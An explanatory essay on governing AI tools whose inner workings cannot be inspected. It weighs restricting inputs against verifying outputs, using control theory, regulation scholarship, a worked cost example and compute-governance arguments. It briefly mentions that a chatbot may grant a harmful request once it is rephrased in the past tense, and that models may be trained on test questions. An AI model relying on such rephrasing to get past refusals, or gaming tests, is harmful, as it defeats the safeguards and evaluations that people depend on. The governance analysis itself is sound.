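# Restricting what goes into AI systems or checking what comes out: governing AI tools that cannot be inspected

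## What can be controlled when an AI system cannot be inspected

Governments, companies and AI laboratories often have to set rules for AI systems whose inner workings they cannot examine. A law firm that subscribes to a chatbot, for instance, can see the questions its staff type and the answers they receive, but not how the system produces those answers. Engineers call this *black-box access*, meaning that a person can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs.

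The firm still has to govern the tool. A *governor* is anyone who sets and enforces rules for an AI system, such as an employer, an agency, a court, a state, or the security team of the laboratory that built it. An *opaque AI tool* is a system that its governor cannot examine. Whether a tool is opaque depends on who governs it, since the laboratory holds files that the law firm will never see.

Two strategies remain. *Input restriction* limits what goes into the system, by rule or by technical barrier. For example, the firm may forbid staff to paste in a client's contract, or it may block the chatbot's website. *Output verification* means checking what the system produces before relying on it or letting it take effect, as when a lawyer looks up every case the chatbot cited. Most policies use some of each, and the dispute is over which to rely on more.

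### Why a system may be closed to its governor

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing it line by line. They set up a *neural network*, a web of simple calculating units, and feed it an immense number of examples. When the network makes mistakes, a training program adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. These strengths are numbers called *model weights*. Together they make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research that tries to read such networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". They use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it.

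A chatbot may refuse a harmful request but grant it when the user rephrases it in the past tense. The developer can read every weight, or adjustable number, in the model and still be unable to explain the difference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred independent experts, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. A model has billions or trillions of weights and spreads each piece of information across many units.

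Other systems cannot be inspected because their owners withhold information about them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large models out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average was 40, down from 58 a year before, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition asked new questions and covered new companies. Companies disclosed especially little about their training data and the computing power they had used. Some had stopped publishing information they used to publish, such as AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, which suggests that much of this secrecy is a choice. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses the term "proprietary opacity" for concealment that operators choose, rather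 than concealment that the system's complexity forces on them.

An AI system may also be impossible to inspect because it runs in another country. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order banning federal agencies from using DeepSeek, a Chinese company's AI software. Kitson (2026), in *US federal agencies are no longer allowed to use DeepSeek*, reports that the order covers DeepSeek's own tools and any third-party application built on the technology. The stated worry, according to The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026), was that sensitive data might end up in China, where an American agency has no power to inspect a server or question the people who run it. Yet DeepSeek is one of the more open developers in that it publishes model weights, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The order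 seems to reach further than the worry about data requires, since an application built on downloaded weights may run entirely on American machines.

Anyone governing an AI system needs to know which of these barriers they face, because each would have to be removed differently. Secrecy ends when the owner publishes or a law compels publication. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) classes institutional secrecy as "accidental" opacity, which people can and should reduce, and distinguishes it from opacity caused by the model's complexity. A disclosure law does little about complexity. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Benchmarks* that even full disclosure of the training data and the network's design does not solve the underlying problem. If the system is foreign, a domestic law may not bind anyone who has the relevant information, however clear the law is. An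 employer whose staff use a foreign company's unpublished model faces all of these barriers at once.

### From chips to actions

Suppose a city housing office uses an AI assistant to read applications, draft letters and book appointments. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the path to such a tool and its effects into seven stages, from the makers of chips to the people who use the product. For each stage, it lists rules that governments have adopted or that someone has proposed.

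Training a large model takes an enormous amount of *compute*, the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations. Specialised chips supply it, and a state can ban their sale to a rival. Most developers use chips owned by a few large cloud companies, which governments can require to identify their customers. These companies can also cut off a customer immediately, whereas a ban on chip sales takes time to have an effect.

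The developer also needs data. It gathers text and images, largely from the web, cleans them, and can leave out material it does not want the model to learn from, such as details of dangerous biology. The law may require companies to get people's consent before collecting data, as Illinois does for biometric data such as face scans. Curl and Rozenshtein add that the US Federal Trade Commission has even ordered the deletion of models whose training data a company had seriously misused.

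The developer then trains the model in two phases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *pre-training*, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips run for weeks or months while the network learns general patterns from the data. *Post-training* needs less compute but a lot of human labour. For example, people may rate the model's answers, and the training program then rewards the kind of answer they prefer. Around this point, a government can require safety tests or a public account of how the developer built the model. Data, compute, chips and methods are the *training inputs*, and rules about them can affect only models that have not been built yet, including new versions of existing ones.

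A product such as ChatGPT is a *system* that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. The company that assembles the system can screen users' requests or the system's responses with a *classifier*, a model that sorts text into allowed and blocked. The developer of a model must also decide how to release it. A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines and lets customers connect to them can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it cannot recall the weights once it has published them.

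Once the housing office is using the assistant, the governor deals with *use inputs*, which are the prompts, documents, permissions and users of a finished system. The office can keep medical records out of the system, remove names from applications, or let only trained clerks log in. It can also ban the tool, as the US Space Force temporarily did with generative AI in 2023 over security concerns.

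When an AI assistant drafts a letter, a clerk can read and sign it before it goes out, and the office can log prompts and outputs so that a court could later reconstruct how a wrong decision came about. Many of an assistant's actions, such as booking an appointment, take effect on somebody else's computer, and the owner may have rules too. Curl and Rozenshtein describe online marketplaces and similar platforms as the last major chokepoint before harm occurs. They mention law professor Jonathan Zittrain's proposal that AI agents carry something like a licence plate, so that a seller of sensitive goods would know when the buyer was software.

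### Borderline cases

Restricting inputs is harder to distinguish from verifying outputs for an *AI agent*, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a calendar, than for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. Suppose the housing office lets its assistant read the calendar but not change it. The permission is a use input because the office supplies it before the assistant starts, but it limits an output, since the assistant cannot book anything, whatever it concludes. It counts as input restriction because nobody looks at what the assistant produced. If the office instead lets the assistant propose bookings and a clerk approves each one, that is output verification.

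The results of an agent's outputs also come back to it as inputs. For example, it searches the web, reads a page it finds and chooses its next step based on that page. A single task may contain dozens of inputs and dozens of outputs, so a rule about "the input" must specify which one it covers.

A classifier that screens questions before they reach the model restricts inputs, while one that screens answers before they reach the user verifies outputs. Human ratings in post-training are harder to categorize because people examine outputs, but only to produce training inputs for a later version, not to decide whether to rely on the answer. The distinction usually depends on whether a person or machine judges a particular output before it takes effect.

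### Checking one output and judging a whole system

A clerk who reads a draft letter is checking one output. The clerk needs to know housing law and the applicant's file, but doesn't need to know anything about the model, because a correct letter is correct even if the system that wrote it is unreliable.

A city deciding whether to buy the assistant, by contrast, wants to know about letters that do not exist yet. It can run a *behavioural test*, which judges a whole system from a sample of its outputs. If the city could draw 1,000 applications at random from those the office will receive, and found no errors in the replies, it could be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3 in 1,000. It cannot sample next year's applications, so it needs some reason to believe that the ones it tests are representative of them.

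Stanovsky and colleagues illustrate such a reason with car safety. US rules mostly call for crash tests at 35 miles an hour (56 km/h). By Newton's second law, F = m × a, the force on a car depends on its mass and how abruptly it slows down. A slower crash involves less deceleration and therefore less force. A car that protects its passengers at 56 km/h should therefore also protect them at 40 km/h. One test covers a range of crashes because a theory connects the tested crash to the others. Drug trials work similarly. Researchers use biology to identify which patient traits matter, such as body weight, and choose volunteers to match.

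Stanovsky and colleagues argue that no such theory exists for neural networks. They imagine a regulator checking that a talking toy refuses dangerous requests. The regulator tries six requests, some dangerous and some safe, and the word "help" happens to appear in every dangerous request and in no safe one. A toy that had only learned to refuse requests containing "help" would pass all six tests, but might still comply with "provide instructions for building a bomb". Barez and colleagues argue more generally that good test results predict later behaviour only if the model produced them through the right internal process, which the results alone cannot establish. Secrecy adds to the problem because a model may have been trained on the test questions without outsiders knowing. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

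The wider the range of tasks an AI tool can do, the more those governing it must rely on this kind of inference. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts models built for one task with models built for none in particular. A bank can test a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay by setting aside some past loans and comparing the model's predictions with the known outcomes. A general-purpose model writes children's stories, legal drafts and computer code, so there is no single task to score it on. Testers instead use sets of questions meant to reveal general abilities. Legislators who want one rule for all such models tend to use the amount of compute or the size of the model. Each of these is a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what the people governing the tool care about. Wang and colleagues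 understand that regulators like proxies because they are easy to define and measure, but think they are often poor stand-ins for the harms that different uses may cause.

### Four settings

In the workplace, employers govern the use of AI tools, which they have usually bought from another company and have black-box access to. They want to prevent leaks, which happen when staff enter a client's secrets or a colleague's personal details, and to keep the tool's errors out of the firm's own work. They therefore restrict what staff may enter and require them to check the output.

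Government guidance is for officials who use much the same tools, and it guards against the same leaks and errors. But people can lose a home or a benefit because of an official's mistake, and judges in the United States have for years consulted computer-generated risk scores when sentencing. The state owes the people affected by these decisions equal treatment and, often, reasons, which are hard to give when nobody can explain the tool's output.

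States use export controls when they fear a rival's capability. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since late 2022, under rules it has changed several times. It has no access to Chinese laboratories and cannot check what their models produce before someone uses them, so it restricts inputs to training.

An AI laboratory limits which employees and programs can reach a model's weights, to prevent theft. It also uses classifiers to check the model's inputs and outputs, because customers may use the model to write malicious software or to get help with a weapon. No one can yet read the network well, including the laboratory, even though it owns every file, can run any test it likes, and is not hindered by secrecy or borders.

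A laboratory also has to worry about rivals stealing its model's capabilities through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A rival with an ordinary customer account can collect such examples by asking questions. Each answer may be accurate and harmless and pass all the laboratory's checks, yet still help train the rival's model.

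## What theories of control say about inputs and outputs

Long before AI, managers had to supervise employees without being able to see what they were thinking. By the late 1970s, organisational researchers were asking when managers should watch people work, when they should measure what people produce, and when they should choose people carefully and then leave them alone. Legal scholars later asked much the same about governments and the firms they regulate. Much of this reasoning also applies to AI tools, but not all of it does.

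### Watching the work or measuring the result

*A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) starts by comparing two departments in a large company's parts division. Purchasing needed only 22 people to buy about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers, while the warehouse needed about 1,400, including about 150 managers, to store those items and ship them to customers. The two departments kept control in different ways. A purchasing agent asked three or four manufacturers for a price, considered how reliable each had been, and picked one. The agent did not have to know whether the manufacturer ran its factory well. In the warehouse, foremen watched people pick and pack, asked why they did a job in a certain way, and checked each worker's daily record.

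Ouchi argues that a manager can measure only what employees do and what results from it. Watching employees helps only if the manager knows which actions lead to a good result. Measuring results helps only if someone can do so with reasonable precision. Ouchi combines the two conditions in a table, with an example for each case:

| | The manager understands the process | The manager does not understand the process |
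|---|---|---|
| **Outputs are easy to measure** | Watch behaviour or measure outputs (Apollo moon programme) | Measure outputs (fashion boutique) |
| **Outputs are hard to measure** | Watch behaviour (tin-can factory) | Select people carefully and rely on shared values (research laboratory) |

Engineers in a tin-can factory understand every step, so if the workers and machines do what they should, the cans will be good and nobody needs to inspect them. Nobody can write down what makes a good dress buyer, but a boutique can measure each buyer's sales, profit margin and leftover stock. The Apollo programme could be controlled by checking either the steps or the result, because engineers could specify every step and anyone could see whether the capsule came back. Hundreds of ground controllers still monitored every step, because even one failure was unacceptable.

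Neither method works in a corporate research laboratory. No set of rules produces discoveries, and it may take people ten or even fifty years to appreciate a discovery's worth. The company therefore hires a few people whose long training has taught them the right values. It also encourages ceremonies such as seminars and journal articles, which remind them what they are trying to achieve.

An opaque AI tool belongs in the right-hand column because its governor cannot examine how it works. Logging everything an AI agent does only partly changes this. The governor may spot an obviously forbidden step, such as deleting a file. But a governor who does not know which steps lead to a good result is in much the same position as someone watching the boutique's buyer choose dresses.

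By Ouchi's reasoning, whoever governs an opaque tool should check its outputs wherever they can be measured. A lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes. A city that asks a chatbot which housing policy will reduce homelessness over the next 20 years is more like the research laboratory, and has to decide what to trust instead. But the Apollo example shows that even a perfect measurement is of little use if it comes after an unbearable loss.

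### Choosing the worker

In Ouchi's table, organizations fall back on careful selection when measurement fails. *Control-Theory in Strategic Human-Resource Management* (Snell, 1992) treats it as a separate method, input control, alongside control of behaviour and of outputs. The "input" is the employee, whom the firm controls through recruitment and training. In Snell's theory, firms should use input control when managers poorly understand what causes good results and lack clear standards for what a good result is.

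The second condition differs slightly from Ouchi's in a way that matters for AI. An office can easily count the letters its chatbot drafts and time how long each takes, but if its managers disagree about what makes a letter good, they have no standard to check those measurements against.

Snell studied how executives at 102 firms chose their controls. Firms with more varied products and markets used more behaviour control. Executives' knowledge of cause and effect and clearer standards helped to explain this. Where the parts of the work depended more closely on one another, standards were less clear and executives used less behaviour and output control. Larger firms used more input control, whatever information their managers had. This result does not fit the theory neatly, because it means that firms sometimes adopt input control even when they can judge the work. Perhaps large employers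 also like rules about inputs because they can apply one rule to thousands of people.

How firms choose their controls does not tell us whether they choose well, and Snell's results concern only the choice.

Firms also use several controls at once. *Organizational control and project performance* uses a survey of Australian construction contractors and information services companies to test a model in which interactions between input, behaviour and output controls affect performance. The data supported eight of the nine hypotheses. If controls interact, an employer cannot assess the value of a ban or a check in isolation.

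### From workers to firms

A government regulating an industry has a similar problem, since it usually knows less about a factory than the people who run it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish rules by the stage at which they intervene. A technology rule tells firms which equipment or steps to use. A performance rule sets a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets each firm decide how to achieve it. Which one works better depends on how much it costs the government to assess the outputs, and on how similar the firms are:

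| | Firms are similar and change slowly | Firms differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs are cheap to assess** | Technology or performance rule | Performance rule |
| **Outputs are costly to assess** | Technology rule | Rules on a firm's own management |

How hard it is to assess an output depends on the harm the regulator is worried about. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, a method known as "poke and sniff". It could catch visibly spoiled meat but was poor at detecting microbes. Similarly, a clerk who reads an AI tool's letter for tone and spelling may miss a wrong date that looks ordinary.

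Coglianese and Lazer also point out in a footnote that a regulator can sometimes assess outputs without measuring them. They give the example of a plant's carbon dioxide emissions, which a regulator can project accurately by knowing what fuel the plant burns. Burning does not destroy carbon, and each tonne that burns completely becomes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, whatever the design of the furnace, so a limit on fuel also limits emissions.

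Few inputs to an AI tool are like carbon in this respect. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, consider a ban on giving AI developers any data about race in order to prevent discrimination. A model can still learn to discriminate from postal codes or other variables that correlate with race, and the ban might make things worse by preventing developers from finding out that their model discriminates. A governor can't predict an opaque tool's output from its input, because that requires knowing what happens in between.

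Coglianese and Crum place AI in the part of the grid where systems differ greatly and outputs are hard to assess. They argue that the worrying outputs are often too numerous or too hard to define, or are practically impossible for an outside regulator to monitor. They make an exception for narrow uses such as an AI-assisted braking system, which can be tested in the same way as any other brake.

Their argument is stronger for a national regulator than for an employer. A regulator would have to monitor millions of conversations that it does not normally see, whereas an employer such as a housing office sees every letter its AI assistant drafts and knows what the letter is for. The same tool may therefore be hard for a regulator to assess but easy for an employer, even though neither understands how it works.

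The economists Khalil and Lawarree (1995), in *Input versus Output Monitoring*, find that the choice between monitoring work and monitoring its results depends on who keeps the surplus. Suppose the principal, who wants work done, is a landowner, and the agent, who does it, is a farmer. If the owner keeps whatever remains of the harvest after paying the farmer, monitoring the farmer's work is more efficient. If the farmer keeps what remains after paying the owner, monitoring the harvest is more efficient. An owner who could choose both the contract and the monitoring would keep the surplus and monitor the work.

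### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

These theories use "input" to mean different things. Snell uses it for the people a firm hires and trains, Khalil and Lawarree use it for what the agent puts into the work, and in the carbon dioxide example the input is fuel. An office that restricts inputs to a chatbot is usually withholding documents. So a finding that input control suits poorly understood work is not evidence that withholding documents suits it.

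Selecting and training staff can have the opposite effect on the quality of work from restricting what an AI system is given. A firm that selects and trains its staff well gets people who do better at every task, including unforeseen ones. An office that withholds a client's file from a chatbot may get a worse letter because the chatbot lacks the facts. The nearest equivalent to hiring is choosing which model to buy or, for a developer, what to train it on.

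Selection also works on people for reasons that do not apply to software. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls groups of AI agents a "partial organizational analogue". They divide up work and pass it along as human teams do, but nobody has socialised them into a profession, and they bear no moral responsibility. Their behaviour depends on prompts, memory, tools and permissions. Ouchi's research laboratory can rely on a scientist's values because years of schooling formed them and colleagues reinforce them. Telling an AI agent that it is a careful reviewer does not reproduce that history, though it may well change what the agent does.

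Liu compared seven ways of organising AI agents on 8,000 simulated tasks, and also examined runs with real language models. Arrangements that imitated human organisations often did worse when they lost information at each handoff, or when the agents repeated one another's errors. Liu offers the simulations as evidence about mechanisms, not as an estimate of how agents perform in general. The simulations are still a reason not to assume that an AI "committee" is as good a safeguard as a human one, since its members may agree because they share a mistake.

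AI tools also differ from employees in ways that favour verification. Ouchi warns that obvious monitoring offends employees' sense of autonomy and can leave them merely compliant, so that they need even closer supervision. An office that checks every letter a chatbot writes does not face this problem with the chatbot, although the clerks who do the checking may get bored. Khalil and Lawarree's result is hard to apply because a chatbot does not bargain over pay or keep any of the surplus. Its supplier does have interests of its own, but those are a matter for the supplier's contract with the office.

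The idea that still holds is that whoever governs an AI tool should compare the cost of judging its results with the cost of controlling what goes into it.

### A worked example

The office in this example and all its figures are invented. Its staff use a chatbot for 1,000 tasks a month, each worth $50. In 2 per cent of the tasks, the document they would enter contains a secret, and disclosing it to the chatbot's supplier costs the office $2,000. Five per cent of the chatbot's outputs contain an error that costs $400 if nobody catches it.

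The office can ban certain kinds of document. The ban blocks 100 tasks, including 18 of the 20 that contain secrets, and the office loses the value of the blocked tasks. The office can also have someone check each output, which costs $10 per task. The checker catches 80 per cent of the errors and corrects them at no extra cost. This example assumes that everyone obeys the ban and that errors are equally common in all tasks.

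| Control | Value of tasks | Loss from disclosures | Loss from errors | Cost of checking | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $0 | −$10,000 |
| Ban | $45,000 | $4,000 | $18,000 | $0 | $23,000 |
| Check | $50,000 | $40,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 | −$4,000 |
| Ban and check | $45,000 | $4,000 | $3,600 | $9,000 | $28,400 |

With no control, the office loses $10,000 a month and would do better not to use the chatbot. The same is true if it only checks outputs. The ban blocks $5,000 worth of tasks but prevents 18 disclosures, which would have cost $36,000. It also avoids the five errors those tasks would have contained, saving another $2,000. The office does best when it uses the ban and the check together.

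This ranking depends on how much a disclosure costs. If each one cost $200 instead of $2,000, the 18 disclosures that the ban prevents would cost $3,600. A task that goes through with a check is worth $36 on average, which is the original $50 minus $10 for checking and $4 for errors that the checker misses. Blocking 100 such tasks therefore also costs $3,600, so an office that already checks would do equally well with or without the ban. Below $200 per disclosure, the office should drop the ban and keep the check.

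The assumption that everyone obeys also matters. An office that doesn't know its real leak rate or its reviewers' real catch rate cannot fill in this table.

### When a check pays

The check improves the result by $6 per task, with or without the ban. To see why, consider a single task. The chance that its output contains an error is 0.05, the chance that the checker catches an error is 0.8, and catching it saves $400. On average the check therefore saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $400 = $16, and it costs $10. In general, a check pays when

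cost of the check < error rate × catch rate × loss per error.

The break-even cost here is $16. With the other numbers unchanged, the check pays only if the reviewer catches more than half the errors, since 0.05 × 0.5 × $400 is $10, the cost of the check. It also stops paying if the tool's error rate falls below about 3.1 per cent. An office may therefore be right to stop checking a tool that has improved, even though each remaining error does as much damage as before. The office should subtract any cost of correcting an error from the loss. At $100 per correction, the break-even cost falls to $12.

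Factories have used an older form of the office's rule, in which the catch rate is 100 per cent. The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed that a manufacturer should inspect either all incoming parts or none. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), it should inspect them all if the share of defective parts is greater than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad one.

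In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set that contained a faulty one. Testing every circuit would have saved money if more than 1 per cent were faulty, but only 0.015 per cent were. The company tested them all, which wasted nearly $18 on each television because each had 60 circuits. In another example, checking a department store's transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. Only one transaction in a thousand contained a mistake, but that was twice the break-even rate, so the store should have checked every transaction.

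The rule holds only if the error rate is stable. Papadakis, a specialist in inspection technology, stresses that a manufacturer has to monitor the process continuously and exclude batches made while the process was out of control. An AI tool's error rate may not be stable, because its supplier can update the model and staff can start using it for new kinds of work. A factory that stops inspecting every part still has to inspect some to make sure that nothing has changed, and an office that stops checking every letter should keep checking a sample for the same reason.

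An average error rate can also combine very different rates for different kinds of task. Suppose half of the office's tasks are legal letters with an 8 per cent error rate, and half are routine memos with a 2 per cent error rate. The overall rate is still 5 per cent, but a check saves $25.60 on a legal letter and only $6.40 on a memo. Without the ban, the office gains $6,000 by checking all 1,000 outputs and $7,800 by checking only the legal letters. The all-or-none rule therefore applies to each kind of task separately, provided the office can tell the kinds apart in advance.

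### Harm done at input and harm carried by output

Checking the chatbot's answers does not reduce the $40,000 loss from disclosures, because the client's document is already on the supplier's computers by the time the reviewer reads the answer. Even if the reviewer caught every error and worked for free, the office would make $50,000 − $40,000 = $10,000 a month, less than half of what it makes with the imperfect ban alone.

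*Harm done at input* occurs when information reaches someone who should not have it, whatever the system then produces. A supplier's promise to delete documents may make a disclosure less harmful, but that protection comes from a contract, not from checking the output. *Harm carried by output* occurs only when someone relies on the result, so a governor can still prevent it by checking the output before then. For example, an invented court case in a draft does no damage until a lawyer files it.

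Input restriction can in principle prevent both kinds of harm, because it acts before the system runs. A ban on using the chatbot for court filings would keep clients' secrets in the office and stop invented cases from reaching a judge. But to stop bad outputs without losing good ones, the governor would have to know beforehand which inputs lead to errors. A clerk can often recognise a secret document by reading it, but nobody in the office can tell from reading a question that the chatbot will answer it with an invented case.

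Some harms occur at both input and output. Suppose a supplier trains its next model on the office's document, and that model later repeats a passage to another customer. The office made the first disclosure when it sent the document. The supplier could still prevent the second by checking what its model produces, but the office could not, because it never sees the other customer's conversation.

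## The case for restricting inputs

Supporters of input restriction include privacy regulators, researchers who want to keep dangerous AI from spreading, and commentators who think AI has become too general for rules about products. They rely on at least four largely independent arguments. For example, an office can forbid staff to paste contracts into a chatbot without having a view on chip sales.

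### Harm that is complete at handover

The simplest argument concerns harm done at input, such as the leak of a client's secret:

1. Some information does harm just by reaching the wrong party.
2. Anyone who types it into another company's AI tool has handed it over before the tool produces anything.
3. Checking the output cannot undo the handover.
4. So the way to prevent this harm is to keep the information out of the tool.

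The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation, similarly requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose. Lawyers call this *data minimisation*. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, tells organisations to work out the minimum they need and hold no more.

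Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave two reasons for the principle in a 2015 report on internet-connected devices. A large store of data attracts thieves and makes a theft worse, whereas nobody can steal data that a company never collected. A company may also use old data in ways its customers never expected. In 2010, the founders of XY, a defunct magazine for gay youth, were negotiating to sell customer records dating back to 1996. FTC staff told them to delete the records, since the subscribers had probably grown up and moved on.

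A recent American case shows how the argument applies to chatbots. Bradley Heppner, a criminal defendant, used the chatbot Claude to write reports on his defence strategy and then gave them to his lawyers. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential, did not protect the exchanges from government inspection. Some of the material may have come from Heppner's lawyers, but according to *SDNY Rules That AI-Generated Documents Are Not Privileged*, a summary by the law firm Cohen & Gresser, he gave up any privilege in that material by sharing it with the platform. The result would have been the same even if the reports had contained no errors.

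But the ruling also depended on the tool's terms. Baker Botts' *Your AI Conversations May Not Be Privileged*, another law firm's account, stresses that consumer chatbots do not promise confidentiality. The argument for restricting inputs depends on entering information disclosing it to someone who should not have it. It may not if the supplier has agreed to keep the information secret or the office runs the model on its own computers.

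Critics of data minimisation point out that the withheld data might have done some good. At the workshop behind the FTC report, one speaker warned that making young companies predict which data they could do without would stifle innovation. Another said that people may later find good uses for data that nobody foresaw when it was collected. President Obama's science advisers wrote in 2014 that limiting collection would not work broadly and might hold back economic growth, and a White House report that year favoured rules on how companies use data. FTC staff replied that companies can often get the benefit with less data. For example, a company planning a skin sensor that recommends nearby clinics could collect a postcode instead of an exact location, and only once the feature exists. Companies can also remove identifying details. In a 2009 experiment, experts tried to identify the patients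 in about 15,000 records with such details removed, and succeeded for 0.013 per cent of them, or about two people.

Limiting inputs to what is necessary works best when the purpose is known in advance. A clerk who wants a chatbot to draft a housing letter can leave out the applicant's name but not the date the tenancy ends. A clerk who wants advice on a complicated case, and does not know which facts matter, will find it harder to judge what is necessary. European data protection law requires data to be adequate as well as limited, so it does not require organisations to withhold as much as possible.

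### Counting what nobody understands

A customs officer can count chips without knowing how a neural network works. Supporters of limits on compute build on this:

1. Developers need a great deal of compute to train the most capable models.
2. A government can detect, measure and withhold compute without understanding the models.
3. So it can influence which models people build, even if nobody can explain how those models work.

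*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) identifies four properties that make compute suitable for restriction. It is *detectable*, because a cluster of 20,000 advanced chips draws more than 25 megawatts and needs a large building with heavy cooling. It is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is *quantifiable*, since officials can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Its *supply chain is concentrated*, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and depends on machines that only ASML produces.

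Sastry and colleagues rate the other ingredients of AI, and the trained model itself, on the same properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | High | High | High | High |
| **Data** | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Algorithms** | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Skilled people** | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| **Trained model** | Low | Medium | Low | High |

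The table supports limits on compute much more than it supports input restriction in general. Anyone who has downloaded a dataset can easily copy it, and in the 1970s the US government failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Documents are also data, so an office that wants to keep them out of a chatbot cannot assume that its rule will be as easy to enforce as a limit on chips.

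Concentration could also fade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) warns that governments have limited time to use it. Meters built into chips, for example, would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

### When the measure drifts

Limiting compute is useful only if compute says something about what a model can do. Researchers have found *scaling laws*, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and training data. The economist Kasy (2025), in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, gives one from Google DeepMind:

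L = A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28 + L₀

L is the model's average error in predicting text, N is the number of weights, and D is the amount of training text. A and B are constants, and L₀ is the error that would remain however large N and D became. Doubling the number of weights shrinks the first term by about 21 per cent, and doubling the text shrinks the second by about 18 per cent, but both take more compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could therefore roughly predict how big an advance a new model would be from what went into it.

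The formula describes one way of building and training a model, however, and a better method can reach the same performance with less compute. Compute can therefore become a less accurate proxy for capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, accept proxies in general, which the law uses all the time, but think this one is getting worse. Their example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 and one of a new kind that spends extra compute on "thinking" before answering. It could beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, but a California bill of that year would almost certainly not have covered it, because the bill applied only to models trained with very large amounts of compute.

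Sastry and colleagues had already conceded that any given capability gets cheaper over time. They replied that the most capable models at any time would still need the most compute, as long as larger training runs kept producing more capable models, and they recommended reviewing thresholds at least once a year. This reply works well for a state that wants to stay ahead of a rival but poorly for one that fears a particular capability, such as helping to design a weapon, because a limit on compute would only delay when many people can afford that capability.

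### Good and bad uses of the same chips

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, objects that computing infrastructure is "inherently dual-use", meaning that it has both harmless and harmful uses. Koonin argues that a training run on rented computers looks the same from the outside as a weather forecast. Limiting AI development would also mean giving up better cancer diagnosis and higher crop yields, and too many people want these benefits for any government to keep the limits in place for long.

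Koonin accepts some input controls, such as screening orders for custom DNA. Laboratories buy this DNA from commercial suppliers, who can check each order against a list of dangerous pathogens. Few people have a good reason to order DNA from these pathogens, so screening can stop harmful orders without blocking much useful research. An order for chips does not indicate the buyer's intent in the same way.

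Koonin probably overstates how alike the workloads look. Ansari reports that classifiers using signals such as power consumption and network traffic have distinguished AI training from other computing with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them against people trying to disguise their training. Governments can also leave most computing alone, because AI chips for data centres made up only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022, according to an estimate by Sastry and colleagues.

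However, a regulator who knows that a customer is training an AI model still cannot tell whether the model will help cancer patients or terrorists, and a general-purpose model may help both. Limiting compute therefore makes sense only if the regulator is willing to lose some good uses along with the bad.

### Too many outputs to govern

Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, arrives at inputs by way of the trouble with outputs:

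1. In a general AI system, the abilities that do good are often the same ones that do harm.
2. Rules about products judge each harm separately and give no credit for the benefits.
3. As AI agents become more autonomous, it gets harder to trace what they do to a decision by a user or a developer.
4. So governments should aim policy at what goes into AI, and at who builds and controls it.

The knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor also make it useful to a criminal who wants to learn. If a victim sues the company, it cannot defend itself by pointing to the many children its model has taught. Responsibility becomes unclear when several people share an agent or give it only vague instructions. Leicht also mentions the theory that smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health. If the theory is true, the harm came from the spread of many products, and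 no regulator could have prevented it by judging a single release.

Leicht is open about the price, which is "some preventable near-future harms", including scams and crimes that AI makes easier.

Leicht's idea of input policy is much broader than input restriction. It includes transparency requirements and rules on the companies that build AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat rules on companies as a separate category from rules on models and rules on uses. They propose regulating any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, which could cover how the company guards its secrets and whether it vets its staff. A duty to publish safety plans does not withhold anything from an AI system, so someone could accept Leicht's whole argument and still oppose every limit on chips or data.

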